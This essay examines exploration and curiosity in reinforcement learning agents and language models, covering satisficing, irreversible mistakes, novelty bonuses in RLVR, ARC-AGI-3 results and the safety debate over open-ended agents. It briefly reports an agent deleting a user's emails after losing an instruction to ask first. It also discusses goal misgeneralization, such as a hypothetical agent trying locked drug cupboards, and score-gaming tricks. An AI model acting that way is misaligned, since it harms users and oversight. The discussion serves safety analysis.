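EIPO limits a novelty bonus, but exploring for task value can also go on too long. An agent looking for the best price on a product may find thousands of online sellers, any of which might be slightly cheaper. Checking them all would serve the task but would rarely be worth the effort.

Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore designed an agent that can settle for a good enough result, which economists call satisficing. Like other agents with randomized value functions, it draws a value function at random, but it does not always take the best action according to the draw. At each step, it looks for a way of choosing actions that requires as little information as possible about the true values $Q^*$, while keeping the expected loss below a limit $D$:

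$$\min\; I(Q^*;\tilde A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\max_a Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\tilde A)\big)^2\Big] \le D$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the action the agent aims to learn, and $I$ measures how much information about $Q^*$ is needed to choose it. If two actions are worth 0.95 and 0.90, picking the worse one gives a squared loss of only 0.0025, so it is hardly worth learning which is better. It is worth learning when the values are 0.95 and 0.15, because the loss is then 0.64.

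In practice, the designer sets a number β instead of $D$. A very large β produces an ordinary agent with randomized value functions, which keeps trying to find the best policy. When β is zero, the agent is indifferent between all actions and acts at random. Intermediate values produce agents that accept different amounts of loss.

The experiments were small. Two used simple grid worlds, where each agent trained for 100,000 frames and could see only part of the map. The first, a room with a single goal, had eight runs per agent. The second, a corridor where more distant goals gave larger rewards, had three. The third experiment used three rivers with a shared starting point. Swimming up the river with the strongest current earned the largest reward, but all three rivers required deep exploration.

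As intended, agents with different values of β performed differently, and some settled for an easier river with a smaller reward. With at least one value of β, the agent also learned the best policy faster than the ordinary agent. This suggests that an agent can benefit from ignoring small differences even if it aims for the highest reward.

Arumugam and colleagues describe the grid worlds as basic checks and leave large-scale tests to future work. The agent also needs more computation at every step, and β has to suit the problem. A poor choice of β might do harm when reward is sparse. On Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that accepted too much loss might not look for reward beyond the first key.

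### When the agent cannot start again

Dying has very little consequence in these benchmarks, because the character returns to the start and the agent keeps everything it has learned. With RND, the novelty return also continues into the next game. An agent that died 10,000 times before it crossed a room could still get an excellent final score, but the same behaviour would be unacceptable in a robot that breaks when it falls.

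Much of the theory also assumes that agents can recover from their mistakes. A common assumption is ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without it. They considered agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that they eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are:

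$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's policy and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it does not count earlier damage. An agent in a trap it cannot escape is acting optimally by this definition, because no policy could do better from there.

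The researchers proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated if it permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. In the real world, an incapacitated agent would normally lose many other abilities too.

Roughly, the argument is that the agent has to keep trying everything. It must be able to succeed in any environment that a computer could simulate, including ones where an action that has always been useless suddenly becomes valuable, and it can never rule out being in one of those. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something with at least a 1% chance of destroying it, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Over unlimited time, its chance of survival falls to zero.

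The theorem assumes that the environment never restarts and that the agent is guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in every computable environment. It also assumes that the true environment offers no course of action that gives almost the maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that had found such a course would have nothing left to gain from exploring. The theorem gives no timescale, so the destruction might come long after the agent has finished any useful task.

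The theorem covers novelty bonuses and also a version of Thompson sampling that draws a possible environment and acts for a while as if it were the real one, even though that agent explores only to earn more reward. The danger comes from requiring the agent to find the best policy in every possible environment. Limiting exploration to the task is therefore not enough to make it safe if the agent must still meet that requirement.

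Stopping exploration earlier reduces the risk of permanent damage over a limited period. If each unfamiliar thing an agent tries has a 0.1% chance of causing such damage, an agent that tries 200 of them has an 18% chance of being damaged, while one that stops after 20 has a 2% chance. An agent that explores for task value may stop early once it has a good policy, but before it has found any reward, it may have to take as many risks as one that explores for novelty.

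Cohen and colleagues propose a different limit on exploration, in which the agent leaves it to a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. In a simple environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best possible policy, and it needs a mentor who can explore safely.

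## Do pre-trained models still need novelty bonuses?

Almost all the agents described so far started with random network weights and had to discover that keys matter. A pre-trained model, such as a large language model, has already learned from a vast amount of text, and often images, before it starts its task. The strongest of these models can now work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. They seem to do this by guessing the rules and testing the guesses, without a novelty bonus. Researchers still add novelty bonuses when they train language models, but for a different purpose.

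### What prior knowledge replaces

Someone who has never played Montezuma's Revenge will still guess that the key opens a door and that the skull is dangerous. An ensemble with randomized priors starts without this knowledge, so its random networks may predict reward at a blank wall as readily as at the key, and the agent has to try both. A model pre-trained on text about keys and doors can assign a high value to the key before the agent has scored any points.

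The benefit of prior knowledge compounds with each move along a route. Suppose an agent needs five moves to reach the first key, and knowing what ladders and skulls do raises its chance of success on each move from one in ten to one in two. The agent then reaches the key once in 32 attempts instead of once in 100,000, and it may not need a novelty bonus to get there.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. If a designer made the skull the prize, an agent that was sure skulls are deadly would avoid it and never discover the reward. A novelty bonus doesn't depend on such assumptions, so it's most useful where they are wrong or where the agent has none.

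### A correct answer as a sparse reward

Many developers train language models with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model receives a problem, often in mathematics, and writes out a response. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the goal of training as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(y,a)\Big]$$

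where $x$ is the problem, $a$ the reference answer, $y$ the model's response and θ the model's weights. The reward $r$ depends only on whether the response agrees with the reference answer. A response can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and good steps along the way earn nothing.

Without pre-training, a language model would almost never find a correct answer by random sampling. If it picked 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would be choosing among 10<sup>500</sup> sequences. A pre-trained model mostly writes sensible steps, so it may already solve a given problem on 1% of attempts. It then has a 63% chance of solving that problem at least once in 100 attempts. For a harder problem that it solves once in a million attempts, the chance is only 0.01%. Pre-training makes reward common on problems the model can solve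 in a modest number of attempts, but reward stays sparse on harder ones.

Researchers use two measures of success here. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A second model that solves every problem 40% of the time has a lower pass@1, at 40%, but its pass@8 is 98%. Training that raises only pass@1 can favour the first model, even though it no longer produces correct answers to half of the problems and so has none to learn from on those problems.

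One remedy is to reward the model for pass@k directly, as *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) does. The model writes a group of responses, and the whole group earns the reward of its best member. This encourages exploration because a small improvement in $p$, the chance that a single response is correct, raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With four attempts, that factor is 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time, whereas under ordinary training it is 1 for both.

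In the experiments, ordinary training raised pass@k only slightly, while training on pass@k even improved single-attempt accuracy. The method doesn't measure novelty. It encourages trying something different only if that might produce a correct answer, which is close to task-value exploration. It still can't help when all $k$ attempts fail, because the group then gets no reward.

### Bonuses for unusual responses

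Other researchers have applied the novelty bonuses from the Atari work to RLVR. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several versions. Song and colleagues reward the outcomes a model reaches with the kind of bonus that theorists derive from counts. Gao and colleagues use RND. Zhou and colleagues score the novelty of a response's meaning, and Tuyls and colleagues look for novelty in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while it writes. Other studies reward entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

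*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, describes one such bonus in detail. It is large when the model itself considered its response unlikely:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}), \qquad\qquad \tilde r = r + \min\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of a $T$-token response, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token. If every token had a probability of 0.9, $B$ is about 0.11, and if every token had 0.5, it is about 0.69. The number α scales the bonus, and κ limits it to a fraction of the original reward.

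Suppose that correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, α is 1 and κ is 4. A predictable correct answer then earns 1.11 and an unusual one earns 1.25. An unusual wrong answer still earns 0, because its bonus is a quarter of a zero reward. If wrong answers earned −1 instead, the bonus would reduce the penalty for an unusual one to 0.75.

With rewards of 0 and 1, *CDE*'s bonus takes effect only after a success, when it discourages the model from always solving a problem the same way. It therefore cannot lead the model to its first correct answer, whereas RND could lead an Atari agent to its first points. The task's reward also limits *CDE*'s bonus at every step.

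A bonus that raises pass@k but lowers pass@1 makes the model more varied but less reliable. Given the success of pass@k training, a developer might have got the variety without losing reliability by changing the reward instead. A fair test of any of these bonuses would therefore report both measures and include pass@k training among the baselines.

### Choosing which questions to ask people

Researchers have studied task-value exploration in language models that learn from human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model trains on its predictions. Since human judgements are expensive, it matters which pairs of responses people see.

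The usual practice is to sample both responses in a comparison from the language model, which *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) calls passive exploration. The best agent in that study used double Thompson sampling instead. Its reward model was an epistemic neural network, which can produce many different reward estimates consistent with the same data, much as an ensemble does. The agent draws one estimate and picks the response with the highest reward under it, then draws another estimate to pick a second response. A person then compares the two.

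Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 0.70 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.60 for C. The standard deviation is 0.02 for A and B but 0.30 for C. A random draw from these estimates then favours C over A about 37% of the time and practically never favours B. Nearly every question will therefore compare A with C, even if B is unusual. An agent that looked for unfamiliar text might have asked people about B instead. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* found that its method reached high performance with far fewer questions.

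*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) takes this further with an algorithm that updates both models as the choices come in. It also uses an epistemic neural network, but selects comparisons by information-directed exploration, which favours those that should give the reward model a lot of information. A comparison can be hard to predict and still provide little information. If people are known to be evenly split over a pair of responses, another answer adds no information. But if half of the plausible estimates predict a 90% chance that the first response is preferred and the other half predict 10%, a single answer raises the probability that one group is right from 50% to 90%.

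The 2026 results show large gains in data efficiency, which the researchers expect to grow as they collect more choices. They credit the combination of the epistemic network, the choice of questions and a small positive nudge added to every reward signal. Only the first two concern exploration. The setting is also easier than Montezuma's Revenge in that every question gets an answer. The results are therefore good evidence that exploring for value saves data on language models, but they are little help in judging whether it can find a reward that almost never appears.

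### A model that judges what looks promising

The original Go-Explore used a designer's rule, such as a preference for places reached with more keys, to choose where to explore from next. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a pre-trained model instead. The algorithm still keeps an archive of states, but the model picks the most promising one from a numbered list of their descriptions. The model also chooses which actions to try from there, and decides whether each state it reaches is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive.

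A pre-trained model replaces much of the hand-written knowledge that Go-Explore depended on. If it has learned what keys are for, it can rank the state with two keys above others without any rule about keys. It can also discard a state that differs from an old one only by a flickering torch.

However, the method does not separate novelty from task value. Its prompt defines a promising state as one "likely to lead to a solution or more novel states", so a model may choose a state for either reason. Its success would show that combining good judgement with an archive is useful. Researchers could test whether the mention of novelty matters by deleting "or more novel states" from the prompt and running the same search.

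### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that tests how well an AI system explores with little information. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player has to infer the rules and the goal, and the only clear sign of success is that a level ends and the next begins.

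The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tried to design the games in *ARC-AGI-3* so that the kind of prior knowledge that helps on Montezuma's Revenge would not help. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished all of it on their first attempt.

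The scoring penalises wasteful exploration. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI system needs $a$, the level scores

$$S = \min\Big(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\Big)^2$$

and later levels count for more. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for that level. In the official tests of large models, a run also stops at five times the human number of actions, where the score would be 4%. Training for billions of frames, as RND did on Montezuma's Revenge, is therefore out of the question within a game. Any curiosity has to pay off within tens or hundreds of moves.

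When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best models scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. All of them were pre-trained, so prior knowledge alone was not enough. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided but 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, software that let the model search its own history of moves with code. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

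### Coverage and knowledge in the early entries

Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation ran a competition on six preview games in summer 2025. Three stayed hidden until the final test. The table shows some of the results on those three, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

| Entry | How it chose actions | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
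| Blind Squirrel | Map of screens, plus a value model after each success | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of screens and untried actions | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model writes code to play | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

The entries that explored widely finished the most levels, but the language model, Fluxonian, needed far fewer actions per level, about 2,400 compared with about 14,200 for StochasticGoose. That is why Fluxonian had the second-highest score in the table despite finishing the fewest levels.

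Two of these entries only partly count as curious. StochasticGoose looked for actions that would have an effect, whether or not the result was new. On one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Blind Squirrel began by avoiding loops and actions that did nothing. Whenever it made progress, it trained a value model to rank actions by how close they brought it to the next success, and from then on it explored for task value.

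The third entry is a purer case of novelty-seeking. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that uses no training. It records every distinct screen and every action it has tried there. If the current screen has an untested action, it tries one, starting with shapes that look like buttons. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a screen that still has one.

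Rudakov and colleagues compared the methods with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. On the three hidden games, their program solved ten levels, random play solved six and Fluxonian solved five. They also tried a version that preferred untested actions on the current screen but had no map for returning to other screens. On one game, this version did slightly worse than choosing at random among the visible objects. As with Go-Explore, novelty helped mainly when the agent could remember unexplored places and return to them.

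In full eight-hour runs, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It failed where there were too many possible screens to list, and it assumes that an action always has the same result. Rudakov and colleagues themselves doubt that curiosity suits such games, because the most novel states may have nothing to do with the goal.

ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search and designed later ones to resist it. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) argues that the 25 public games released in March still have this weakness, because simple strategies such as repeating one action get through all of them. Liew's agent explores, checks what it has found and then plans. Using a very small language model, it solved four of the 25 games, while a version without the exploration phase scored zero. Exploring first helped that agent,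 but scores on the public games are weak evidence of intelligent exploration.

### How the later models explored

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. That month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the remaining difficulty to memory. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning between moves and dropped old parts of the conversation. The score tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old parts instead.

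The next generation did far better. The table compares the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, with harnesses adapted to each company's models. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the December 4 results.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
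|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With an adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so the overall scores are more reliable than details like this one. Even so, the model is the same in both columns, so the large difference between harnesses comes from what it can remember.

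ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In a harness that let it run code, it built separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

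Other developers have built this way of playing into the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program, tests the program against every move so far and then uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The comparison slightly favors Schema because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

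Schema and ICM, the curiosity module from 2017, both depend on prediction errors. ICM rewards the agent for each error, so the agent looks for more. Schema uses errors to correct its program, and the model isn't rewarded for finding errors that don't affect its plan. It still has to explore broadly at the start, because any rule might matter until it has guessed the goal. This early exploration resembles that of an agent with randomized priors before its first reward.

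Smaller open models have followed the same path. Tufa Labs, which won the preview competition with StochasticGoose, moved to a language model for the 2026 contest. In its midyear entry, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.6 wrote and ran Python as it played (ARC Prize, 2026). The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and attributed its progress to better base models and to letting the model see images as well as text. The second-placed entry had a rule for ending exploration. Once clicks on a type of object had repeatedly done nothing, it stopped clicking on that type for the rest of the level. By December, Tufa Labs had won the full competition with 72.56%, though on different games from 2025's.

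None of these descriptions includes a novelty bonus during play, but they do not establish how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models. A bonus in training could have helped to produce the habit of testing guesses. The models can also still use one important piece of prior knowledge in these games. The standard instructions say that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and anyone who knows games can guess that winning means matching a pattern or reaching an exit. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will test whether AI systems can invent ideas that are new to them, so prior knowledge should be a weaker substitute for seeking novelty there.

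## Does competition favour agents with unbounded curiosity?

Whether future agents keep seeking novelty will depend partly on what pays. If curious agents do better work, a developer that limits exploration to the task could lose customers to rivals that don't. This argument has four premises:

1. Seeking novelty improves performance on tasks that customers pay for.
2. Limiting exploration to the task costs enough performance to matter commercially.
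3. Nothing cheaper gives the same benefit.
4. Rival developers will not accept the same limit.

All four conditions have to hold. For instance, if every rival accepted the limit, all agents might be somewhat worse, but no developer would fall behind another.

A developer could train two versions of an agent with equal computing power, one with a novelty bonus and one without, and compare them on paid work such as fixing software. This would test whether seeking novelty helps and how much performance a limit on it would sacrifice. The Atari comparisons have this form, but Atari scores have no commercial value. To look for a cheaper substitute for the bonus, the developer could give the second version an archive of past discoveries or more pre-training. Evidence on whether rival companies would accept a limit would come from their training records, their public commitments and what happens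 when one of them adopts a limit alone.

### Open-endedness without curiosity

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define the term through an observer who watches what a system produces, such as a series of aircraft designs, and tries to predict what comes next. If $\ell(t,T)$ is the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items, the system is open-ended when

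$$\text{novelty: } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \text{ for some } T' > T$$

$$\text{learnability: } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \text{ whenever } t < t' < T$$

A sequence is novel if a harder item to predict always comes later, and learnable if seeing more items helps the observer predict later ones. A television showing static is not novel for long, because the observer soon learns that every picture is random. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels is novel but not learnable.

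They argue that a superhuman system needs knowledge that no human has recorded. A fixed collection of human data is unlikely to contain that knowledge, or enough examples of how people make discoveries. The system therefore has to form hypotheses, test them and build on the results, as scientists do.

This is a plausible case for continuing to explore, but a system can meet the definition of open-endedness without being curious. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. AlphaGo found those strategies as a by-product of training to win games.

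POET trained a population of agents in environments that gradually changed, and sometimes moved an agent from one environment to another. The agents eventually solved environments that directly trained agents could not. This is good evidence that variety can improve performance. However, the variety came from the way POET altered the environments, so the result doesn't show that agents should seek novelty.

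Hughes and colleagues also recognise that undirected search can be useless. In a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system might spend its time on obscure theorems, and they say that how to steer such a system without ending its open-endedness is an unsolved problem. A developer with paying customers would still have a strong reason to steer it.

### Learning over a lifetime

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give a second argument for more exploration. They agree that human data "reduced the reliance on exploration", as the results with pre-trained models suggest. But they think human data also limits what an agent can achieve. If people judge an agent's proposals in advance, the agent can't learn a strategy that those people underrate.

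This mainly challenges the idea that pre-training is an easy substitute for exploration. Pre-training may replace exploration only within the limits of human knowledge. Their example of going further is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

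Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn continuously for years, from measurable results in the world. If a user asked an agent to improve their fitness, its reward would combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and could change over time depending on how satisfied the user was. Such an agent might give up progress this month to learn something useful for next year. This kind of deep exploration serves the task and needs no reward for novelty itself.

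### What the companies say

Two companies have raised large sums to pursue these ideas. Recursive was worth $4.65 billion when it launched publicly in May 2026, according to Amazon (2026), which later agreed a $410 million cloud computing deal with the company. Recursive argues on its home page that evolution and human culture produced intelligence by building up an archive of "interestingly different discoveries". It concludes that the fastest route to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms.

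Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver leads, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Fortune, 2026). Sequoia, one of its investors, describes a system that would "endlessly discover knowledge and skills" without human data. Huang and Lin add in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will have no pre-training.

The founders know the field well but are hardly neutral. Tim Rocktäschel, a co-founder of Recursive according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, also co-wrote the paper by Hughes and colleagues. The investments show that some investors expect open-ended methods to be profitable, but they don't show that the methods are.

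Recursive has published some results. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It beat the previous best on three benchmarks:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model in five minutes (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
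| Train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up programs for graphics chips (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

These tasks are commercially useful, but people choose the "target objective" that the system works towards. Recursive counts a gain only after checking that it did not come from chance or from a trick that raises the score without doing the task. The company credits principles from open-ended algorithms, but the comparison with earlier records does not show how much those principles contributed.

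*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), in which coding agents rewrite their own code, tested the effect of keeping an archive of earlier agents, any of which the system can build on. Without the archive, the system always modified the newest agent and made very little progress on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software problems. *Hyperagents* (2026) also removes the archive to test what it calls open-ended exploration. As with Go-Explore, this comparison supports keeping a memory of promising starting points but does not test a reward for novelty.

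None of this is direct evidence that competition has pushed a developer into building curious agents. Direct evidence would be something like a record of a company adding a novelty bonus because a rival's agent had done better with one. The published accounts of how the largest developers' models play ARC-AGI-3 also do not show whether those models were trained with a novelty bonus.

There is slightly more evidence on whether developers would hold back if others did not. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he co-founded Recursive because he believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI and that careful people should therefore work on it, though he takes the risks seriously. If many developers reason this way, each will expect the others to continue even if it adopts a limit itself. But Clune's claim is about self-improving AI, which might improve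 itself just as well with task-limited exploration.

### The safety objection

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (first released as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) reply that developers should address the risks of open-ended systems before deploying them widely. They don't dispute that open-endedness could be powerful, but they object mainly that a system that keeps producing novelty becomes harder to predict, so passing a safety test today is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

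Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. If they are right, competition on speed and novelty will reduce safety unless developers decide otherwise. But they argue for this trade-off without measuring it. A limit that stopped an agent from wasting time on useless novelty might make it both safer and faster.

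Their practical examples are also only indirectly about novelty. OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while its community registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Separately, an OpenClaw agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting a user's emails. Both cases suggest that a popular product's capabilities can develop faster than its safeguards. However, the agent that deleted emails was still pursuing its task, so limiting its curiosity would not have helped.

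Sheth and colleagues do not want to restrict all open-ended research. They suggest looser limits for art and games, and tighter ones where mistakes could be severe or irreversible. They propose keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, or capping how much each new product can differ from the last so that human reviewers can keep up. Both proposals might slow discovery, and it is unclear how much performance a developer would lose.

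### The alignment tax on exploration

Researchers call the performance a developer gives up for safety the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model afterwards. If the score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is 3 points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on human preferences has lowered scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In one study it covers, better safety also came with larger losses elsewhere.

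Those studies measured safety training, so their figures don't cover limits on exploration. But the same subtraction works if $\Phi$ compares a novelty-seeking agent with one whose exploration serves its task, provided both have the same base agent and training. The tests by Ali Taïga and colleagues allow a rough estimate, with RND as the novelty-seeking agent and NoisyNets as an imperfect stand-in for task-value exploration.

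On Montezuma's Revenge, RND outscored the limited agent, NoisyNets, by 297 points after 50 million frames, or 11% of RND's score. After 200 million frames, the gap was 2,764 points, or 53%. On Solaris, NoisyNets outscored RND by 1,341 points. NoisyNets also scored higher than RND on most of the 60 games tested.

A low average cost can therefore obscure a large increase on a few tasks. Suppose a developer spends equally on 57 tasks, and limiting exploration doubles the training cost of three. Its total cost rises by about 5%, which it might accept in return for safer agents. But if those three tasks are searches for new medicines and bring in half its revenue, a limit that prevented its agents from doing them would ruin the developer. The competitive argument is therefore stronger for developers that sell discoveries than for those that sell routine work.

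Developers also consider more than performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that they are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add to their existing training and does little harm to general capabilities. Leaving out a novelty bonus is very simple, but replacing it with a large ensemble of value functions is harder, even if the ensemble explores better.

### Does selection by score remove useless curiosity?

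Customers mostly pay for results. A coding agent that reads unrelated files out of curiosity costs more to run and fixes no more bugs, so a developer that compares versions by score and cost should remove this behaviour. On this view, competition favours novelty-seeking only when it improves results enough to justify its cost. Agent57's controller made a similar selection on a small scale, choosing among policies by game score alone.

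Selection by score can remove exploration that would have helped later. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, for example, it might discard a weak agent that would have had a strong descendant. A developer can guard against this by keeping weak versions in an archive, without rewarding any agent for being different.

Developers can also miss small losses in performance when they select agents. Suppose a curious habit lowers an agent's score by 1%, while scores vary by about 5% between training runs. A developer would need around 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No developer would train a large model that many times to check one habit. Curiosity that lowers scores only slightly may therefore survive competition without being favoured by it.

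### Exploring in training, acting in deployment

A developer may not have to choose between curious and task-limited agents, because it can use curiosity in training and leave it out of the product. Go-Explore did this by searching first and then training its final agent on the score. NGU's results suggest that switching off the novelty reward at the end often helps, though not on Montezuma's Revenge.

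Confining exploration to training works best when the developer has a good simulator. Silver and Sutton point out that earlier game-playing agents did not move from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. For example, a new drug still needs trials on real patients. An agent that runs such trials has to explore after deployment, but it does so because discovery is its task.

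Even an agent whose weights never change may have to explore during a task. A model playing an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game must try actions to find out what they do, and an agent repairing a program it has never seen must inspect it. Some deployed agents therefore need to explore, but they don't need to continue once exploration stops helping.

Some agents also change themselves while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while fixing software. If more products work this way, training and deployment will become less distinct, and developers will find it harder to promise that exploration ended before release.

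### Can a drive outlast its reward?

An agent keeps the behaviour that a novelty bonus taught it after the bonus is switched off. Training uses rewards to adjust the agent's weights, and once training ends, those weights determine what it does. Pathak and colleagues' Super Mario agent, which had trained only on curiosity, kept advancing when they moved it to a new level without further training. An RND agent that had learned to jump back and forth over a skull would presumably keep jumping too.

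More training on the task score can remove such habits, but only where they lower the score. In many games, reaching new places also earns points, so a final phase of training may never penalise an interest in new places. An agent trained in buildings where every unopened door led to a reward might have learned to look for rewards or to open doors, and its score would be the same either way. The difference would matter in a hospital, where an agent that had learned to open doors might try to open locked drug cupboards.

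Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Hughes and colleagues list it among the risks of open-ended AI. It could happen even if the agent never received a novelty bonus, because an agent can learn to value unfamiliar places from the task's own reward. Banning novelty bonuses would therefore not guarantee an agent without curiosity.

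Sheth and colleagues compare the danger to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, and people acquired a taste for sugar because it helped them survive. They kept that taste when sugar became plentiful. The analogy makes a lasting drive plausible but doesn't show how likely one is in an AI system. An experiment could measure this by training two agents, one with a novelty bonus and one without, then training both on score alone. Both agents would then enter a world where they lose points for visiting new places. If the agent that had received the bonus made more detours than the other, the bonus would have left a lasting effect.

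### More exploration, adaptive exploration or lasting curiosity

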